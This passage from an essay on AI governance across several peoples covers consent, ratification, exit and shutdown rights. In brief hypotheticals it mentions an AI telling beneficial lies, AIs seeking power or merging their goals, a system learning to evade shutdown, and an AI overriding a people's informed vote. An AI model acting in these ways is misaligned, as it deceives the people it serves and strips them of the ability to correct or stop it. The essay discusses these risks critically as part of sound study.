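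The objection to taking laws from a machine is a problem for idealized consent even by its own standard. If the members of B would, on reflection, want their votes to bind, an AI acting on their idealized values must respect B's No vote, so both positions recommend the same thing. They differ only if the AI concludes that B would not mind having its vote ignored, which is the conclusion B's voters have most reason to distrust.

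Revel and Pénigaud compare AI summaries of a collective will to a compass, which shows possible directions but does not prescribe a route. On this approach, the AI would publish its prediction and the mistakes it attributes to voters, and B would decide whether to vote again.

A second vote would also test the prediction. Suppose that such predictions are right nine times out of ten. When one is right, there is a 30 per cent chance that voters still say No the first time because they have misunderstood, and when one is wrong, there is a 90 per cent chance of a No. After the first No, the chance that the AI was right falls from 90 per cent to

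0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 75 per cent.

Suppose the AI then explains the misunderstanding, so that a people that really would agree has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing again, while the chance for a people that would not agree stays at 90 per cent. After a second No, the chance that the AI was right is

0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, because there is no idealized people to check a prediction against. The example still illustrates why an informed refusal should count heavily against the AI. Even when the AI is probably right about what B would accept, it does not have B's consent.

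B's government should not keep repeating the second vote until the answer is Yes, and the AI should not exaggerate the dangers of resistant bacteria to get that answer. Kazeev and Phan observe that a system rewarded only for good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, such as overstating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a constraint that good results cannot outweigh.

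The other two peoples, A and C, can protect themselves without a theory of what B really wants. Resistant bacteria cross borders, so A and C could refuse B's meat on public health grounds, an exception allowed by *Cassis de Dijon*. If B had earlier agreed to settle farm rules by double majority, they could also outvote it. An outvoted people knows that it has lost and can campaign to repeal the rule. But if A and C justify the rule by B's supposed agreement, B officially has nothing to complain about.

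### Three ways to arrange the system

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging how much power an organisation has passed to democratic processes. At level 0 the organisation decides alone, and at level 1 a public process informs its decision. At level 2 the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. From level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4 such processes start automatically in certain conditions, for example before a company releases a new model. At level 5 the public also controls the rules about when and how to hold them.

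An AI could match everyone's idealized values and still leave its operator at level 0 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, because they define a democratic process by a kind of equality among its participants, and idealizing people's values involves no participants. The scale also needs an addition for demoicracy, because a single worldwide process could reach level 5 while treating all the peoples as one electorate.

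A single AI could have several bases and a joint rule for shared matters. The peoples would assent when they ratified the system, and afterwards it would act on its own reading of them. A people that wanted to correct its base would have to ask the operator, so the operator would hold great power even if it meant well. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide about how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of its rules where the public disagreed with them, but rejected other proposals, including custom political content, as too risky. That may have been sensible, but it is level 1, and most peoples would want more from a system that made decisions for them.

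Alternatively, each people could have its own AI, which would negotiate with the others, perhaps by Nash's bargaining rule. A parliament could give its AI a mandate, as the Danish parliament's European committee does for ministers before Council meetings, and replace the AI if it strayed. Mistakes would be easier to correct because a people could change its own AI without changing anyone else's. But rich peoples would have better negotiators, and a few companies might build most of the AIs.

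Audrey Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk given at Google DeepMind, argues that AIs perfectly loyal to those they serve can still conflict with one another. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes small, local AIs called *kami*, after the spirits in Japanese Shinto that belong to one river or forest. Each would look after one place or community. Designers would cap its resources and set an expiry date, and it could take on a wider task only with fresh democratic approval. The kami would follow shared rules in dealing with one another, and a national one would step in only where a city's could not cope. People could contest a kami's decisions, audit it or leave. Tang's communities overlap and need not be peoples, so the proposal is looser than demoicracy, but it shares the aim of cooperation without a single ruler.

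Commenters on the published talk doubted that the limits would hold. One argued that groups of AIs are unstable because those that seek power tend to gain it, and that the limits would have to bind every successor the AIs built. The AIs could also merge by agreeing to pursue a mixture of their goals, and humans would have little to offer in that bargain. Another commenter objected that Tang assumes the AIs are already mostly loyal. Tang replied that the proposal addresses conflict among loyal AIs, and that caps on scope and budget keep more capable AIs from pursuing one goal without limit.

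A third reader agreed that powerful AIs tend to start pursuing long-range goals, but questioned how quickly this would happen, because constantly updating a very large network might use more energy than running many specialised systems. There is little evidence on either side. A merger of the AIs would be a particular problem for demoicrats, because the AIs would have merged on behalf of peoples who had declined to merge themselves.

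In the third arrangement, AIs only advise and each people ratifies. Taiwan has tried something similar within one people. According to Tang, who took part, the government sent 200,000 text messages inviting citizens to help decide how to deal with fraudulent online advertisements that used faked videos of famous people. It chose 447 citizens to represent the population, and they met online in 44 groups while language models transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals. The final package won more than 85 per cent support, and parliament changed the law within months. People who want to stop fraud have less to divide them than two peoples arguing over water, but the citizens and their parliament did make the decision themselves.

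The arrangement is slow, and a people cannot hold a referendum on every vaccine delivery. Parliaments could ratify routine matters in batches, though any people could still delay a decision that others needed urgently. Ratification could also become a formality. Revel and Pénigaud ask who would feel qualified to resist a judgment that everyone believed to be superintelligent. Tang compares letting AI make our decisions, even good ones, to sending a robot to the gym to exercise for us.

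| | One AI with several bases | One AI per people, negotiating | Advisory AIs, each people ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent | Once, to the system and its rules | To each AI's mandate | To each decision, or each batch |
| Correction | Through the shared operator | Each people changes its own AI | Each people can refuse the advice |
| Exit | Hard, since no other system may exist | Easier, though joint agreements remain | Easiest while a people can still decide without advice |
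| Power of the builder or operator | Greatest | Divided, unless a few companies build every AI | Least, but it frames the choices |

The advisory arrangement does best on assent and correction, so it suits basic rules and decisions that are hard to reverse. A single AI with several bases is faster, and a people might reasonably accept it for tasks such as allocating emergency supplies, where delay causes deaths and a mistake affects only one delivery. If so, the peoples should agree on the limits beforehand. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up their scale can be dangerous when the public process is poor, because the result is binding even if participants were badly informed.

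### Leaving a system that acts everywhere

Steingrüber and Baum ask when an AI's rules coerce its users, and give the example of a shopping assistant that refuses on moral grounds to buy meat. Like a supermarket that sells only vegan food, the assistant does not coerce customers who can easily use another one or buy the meat themselves. If everyone had to shop through it, its designers would coerce anyone who wanted meat. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several AIs with different rules available for every purpose. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise want groups to be free to leave a system, or to copy it and develop it in their own way.

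The designers of an AI have less need of people's consent if those people can always choose another one, so consent matters most where there is no alternative. Suppose one very capable system managed energy, research and trade across most of the world, and one people wanted to leave. The system could stop acting on their territory, but they would lose its services and still feel its effects on prices, the climate and military power. Norway is in a much milder version of this position. It is outside the EU but applies most of the single market's rules, without a vote on them, because its economy depends on that market.

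Leaving would be worse still if the system also stopped taking B's values into account, because its actions would still affect B. A meaningful right to leave would therefore have to come with a duty not to harm peoples that left. B would also need the engineers, computers and electricity to manage alone. Article 50 gives a departing member two years to negotiate, but a people that had let its own institutions decay might need decades.

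B would also have to be free to leave the system. If the operator could prevent B from leaving, B would be dominated in Pettit's sense even if the operator never did so. Several peoples could share control over shutting the system down. If any one people could stop it everywhere, each could veto services the others needed, and if all had to agree, it would be very hard to stop. It would be better to let each people switch it off at home and let a majority suspend it everywhere. Neither control would work if the system had learned to evade being shut down.

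### A people that wants to rule its neighbours

A people's values may still be harmful after they are idealized. Yudkowsky expected hatreds to cancel out when an AI considers everyone's wishes together, but this works less well when each people has its own base. After calm reflection, B might still believe that it should rule its neighbours. An AI with several bases would find this belief in B's base, and an AI that served B alone would try to put it into effect.

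The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what we ourselves get, from external ones, which concern what others get. Designers could let the AI act on B's wishes about its own life and ignore its wishes about how others should live. But the two kinds are hard to separate, because B may also want, with good reason, its neighbours to stop polluting a shared river or to give up nuclear weapons. Demoicrats would do better to ask whether acting on a wish would give B arbitrary power over another people.

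*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) suggests how a rule for shared matters could include such a test. It argues that an option should not count as having a society's consent if too few people support it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. The paper is about individual voters, but peoples could take their place. A plan for a large people to run a small neighbour's ports would then fail because of the burden on the neighbour, however many people supported it. The peoples would still need a court or similar body that none of them controlled to decide which burdens are disproportionate.

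That body should judge peoples by what they do, not by what an AI predicts they value. If the AI reduced B's vote because it predicted that B wanted conquest, it would punish B for something B had not done, and the designers could use such predictions to silence rivals. The AI can refuse to help B blockade a port without reducing B's vote. Judging peoples by their actions also protects a people whose values the AI has misread.

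### Fixing a culture as it was

In 1983, 67 per cent of Irish voters approved a constitutional ban on abortion, which voters repealed in 2018. An AI acting on a model of Irish values from 1983 could have kept the ban in place long after most people had stopped wanting it. An AI with a better model might have predicted the change and recommended ignoring the 1983 result.

This is a serious argument for idealization, because other people suffer while a majority makes up its mind. Thousands of Irish women a year travelled to Britain for abortions in the meantime. But in 1983 nobody could have told whether the AI had predicted what the Irish would come to think or reproduced the opinions of more liberal countries in its data. A people that let an AI overrule it because of such a forecast would also have to accept being overruled when the AI forecast a change in the other direction, towards values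 most of its members now find repugnant.

An AI can also entrench a culture by acting on it. Kazeev and Phan discuss *wasta*, the use of personal connections in Arab countries. In the World Values Survey, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly got jobs this way. Kazeev and Phan see this as a rational response to institutions that favour insiders. If an AI treated wasta as a cultural value and helped people use it, it would strengthen those institutions, and the next survey would seem to confirm that people valued wasta.

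Designers could require regular renewal. Tang's kami would expire on a set date, and Ovadya and colleagues allow for processes whose results bind for only two years. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that because cultures revise their values, any system that treats the human good as settled will quickly become oppressive.

Updating too often is also dangerous, because an AI that advised millions of citizens every day would influence the values it later measured, and could mistake its own influence for a change of mind. A people would therefore need schools, newspapers and public meetings that did not depend on the AI, and would have to decide for itself when the AI's account of its values was out of date. The AI should also wait for the people to approve a new account before acting on it, since otherwise every update would change their instructions without their consent.
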